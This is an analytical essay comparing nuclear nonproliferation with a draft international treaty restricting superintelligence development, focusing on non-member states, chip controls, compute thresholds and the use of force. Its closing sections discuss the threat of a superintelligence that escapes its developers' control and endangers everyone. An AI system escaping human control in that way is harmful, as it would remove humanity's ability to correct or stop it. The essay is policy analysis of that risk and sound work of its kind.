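Large AI projects are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues measure the size of data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

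Large data centres are easier to detect by their power use than centrifuge plants. A data centre with 10,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts on the assumption above, whereas a centrifuge plant able to make a bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on less than one. But finding a building does not show what it is used for. American officials knew about Dimona from 1960, yet eight visits there failed to reveal what Israel was doing. A data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves ordinary customers, and a non-member does not have to let anyone in to check.

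### Companies, researchers and pressure

Few organisations can currently build a leading model. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

Most of these researchers work for private companies, which changes how pressure on an outsider would work. Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred mainly countries that depended on the United States. Many AI companies would be vulnerable in the same way because they need foreign chips, customers and investors, but an outsider with its own chips and a large home market would not be.

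Companies can also make the problem worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff wrote the Scher draft, expects firms outside an agreement to undercut those inside it because they would not have to pay to comply with safety rules. MIRI also worries that researchers would move to non-member states. Khan brought centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and a few people who know how to train a leading model could be as valuable to a government that is behind in AI.

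### How fast a limit becomes outdated

The amount of uranium that a bomb needs gives nuclear inspectors a stable number to work with. AI has no equivalent. According to a historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. On their assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. If a model takes C operations to train today, N such chips could train an equally capable one after y more years of progress in about

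time in seconds = C / (N × 10¹⁵ × 3ʸ)

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to keep any group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long they would take to produce an equally capable model if the trend continued.

| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
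|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

An outsider with 10,000 smuggled chips, about 1 per cent of the number estimated above for China, could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours today. Companies had already trained models beyond this limit by 2025, so that would not be dangerous in itself. But it shows that chip controls lose their effectiveness unless research slows as well.

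The draft therefore bans some AI research too, and lets its technical body tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the governing council objects. Members might accept this, but non-members would continue their research and could publish it. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through research. That is plausible if the trend depends on large experiments, but a single invention can matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

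Nuclear institutions move too slowly to be a good model for keeping up with AI. The exporters took five years to complete one review of enrichment technology. If an AI agreement updated its control lists at that pace, each new list would cover chips and models that outsiders no longer needed.

### How a draft treaty would treat non-members

The MIRI draft is the most detailed proposal for dealing with states that stay out of an AI agreement. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first governing council. MIRI acknowledges in the draft that the political will for this does not exist.

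| Provision for non-members | Nuclear precedent | How the precedent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Members must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop a non-member's project | Article I of the nonproliferation treaty, which only forbids helping | All three holdouts built weapons |
| Members presume against selling them chips or chipmaking equipment | Article III and the exporters' 1992 rule | It slowed programmes, but China kept supplying Pakistan and the exporters exempted India |
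| Only members may run large groups of chips, under supervision | Article IV, on peaceful nuclear technology | It appealed to states that wanted trade, and did not move the holdouts |
| Members' citizens and companies may not assist banned research anywhere | Resolution 1540 | Many states passed laws, but enforcement is uneven |
| The draft encourages members to watch non-members' projects | Intelligence on Iran, Syria and North Korea | It exposed secret sites, often late |
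| Members may use sanctions, then sabotage or seizure | Sanctions on North Korea, attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran | North Korea kept arming, and the attacks destroyed plants but cost inspectors access in Iran |
| A state that leaves has 12 months to help neutralise its chips, and members may still act against it afterwards | Proposals to make withdrawal under Article X costlier | Treaty members never adopted them |

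The supply provisions have the best support in the nuclear record. They don't require the outsider's consent, and the small number of chipmakers makes them easier to apply than nuclear controls were. The draft is stricter about factories than about chips. Even members would need the council's unanimous approval to buy chipmaking equipment, because a member might build up an industry and then leave. This rule addresses the weakness North Korea and Iran exposed in the nonproliferation treaty, which lets members lawfully acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants.

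The incentives are less convincing. MIRI suggests offering members access to the coalition's computing power and technical help, and banning imports of AI services from non-members. Similar offers helped bring in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, but only after their governments had stopped seeing much use for a bomb. A state that believed superintelligence would make it secure or dominant would want far more than access to supervised chips.

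The draft departs most from nuclear practice on the use of force. The nonproliferation treaty gives members no right to attack a holdout. Under the draft, a member could act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members would not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but they could not obstruct reasonable measures by members that did.

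The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That reading is disputed because the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981. A treaty also cannot take away the legal rights of states that never signed it. Other governments may tolerate such attacks anyway, as many did after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, but an outsider with nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous to attack.

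North Korea and Iran are poor examples for a treaty that must not fail even once, though MIRI calls them good historical examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology against international norms. North Korea built its arsenal despite sanctions, and the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium.

The draft also repeats a weakness of the Security Council. A special inspection at short notice needs the consent of every council member, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would run its own checks on the other, which might compensate, but smaller members would have to trust them.

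*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of the limits into the chips themselves. For example, a chip could need a renewable licence to keep working. A supplier could then refuse to renew the licence of a customer who left the agreement, much as Russia can stop sending fuel to Bushehr. This would disable chips that a non-member already has, which ordinary export controls cannot do. Much of the technology is not ready, and Scher and colleagues expect that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five more years to develop.

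### Can the chip suppliers contain an outsider?

MIRI argues that a treaty on superintelligence can work even if some states don't join. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no other state could make the most advanced chips. Non-members' existing chips would age, they could rent more only under supervision, and any attempt to gather enough for a large training run would be fairly easy to detect. Most non-members would then be too far behind to matter, and members could concentrate on monitoring the few exceptions.

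This argument is strong for the next few years if China joins, but weak if China stays out, and it gets weaker as chips spread and methods improve. The nuclear exporters had a similar advantage in the 1970s and used it to delay programmes they could not stop. The delay helped only when the state's own circumstances changed. Delay is more useful in AI if researchers use the time to learn how to control advanced systems, since members could then relax the ban.

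The opposite argument is that any delay ends with the first success. In a footnote about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, Scher and colleagues say that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The governments of these four states have chosen not to use their bombs in war, and fear of retaliation gave them good reason. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, their intentions would no longer matter, and threats of retaliation could not deter an accident.

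The number of outsiders might also matter much less for AI than it did for the bomb. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance that today's methods would produce a superintelligence nobody could control, whoever used them. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent whether one outsider builds it or five do, because they would all fail for the same reason. Reducing the number from five to one would gain time but no lasting safety. If the danger came instead from each developer's own carelessness, with a separate 10 per cent risk for each, five outsiders would raise the chance to 41 per cent, and limiting their number would help as much as it did with the bomb. AI is therefore closest to a true weakest-link problem if the flaw is in the technology rather than in the people using it.

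Experts disagree about how likely such a flaw is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower. Other AI dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, look more like the nuclear case, because each additional state that restrains its developers removes some of the risk.

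If the uncontrolled-system argument is right, outsiders would also have different motives from the nuclear holdouts. A bomb protects its owner, which is why India and Pakistan keep theirs. A superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builder along with everyone else, so a government convinced of the danger would have no reason to build one. The likely holdouts would be governments that did not believe the warnings or thought a rival would go ahead anyway. Evidence about the technology might persuade the first group and reliable verification might persuade the second, though neither would have been enough to persuade Israel or Pakistan to forgo nuclear weapons.

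If the most pessimistic view is correct, governments could not use some of the methods they used to manage nuclear outsiders. Washington could accept a hidden Israeli arsenal, and nuclear exporters could trade with India, because both expected to survive the result. A coalition that thought one superintelligence would be fatal could not make a similar bargain with a state that was building one. It would have to deny that state the means to build it and, if that failed, use force. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite such denial, and attacks on Iran have not resolved the dispute over its nuclear program.
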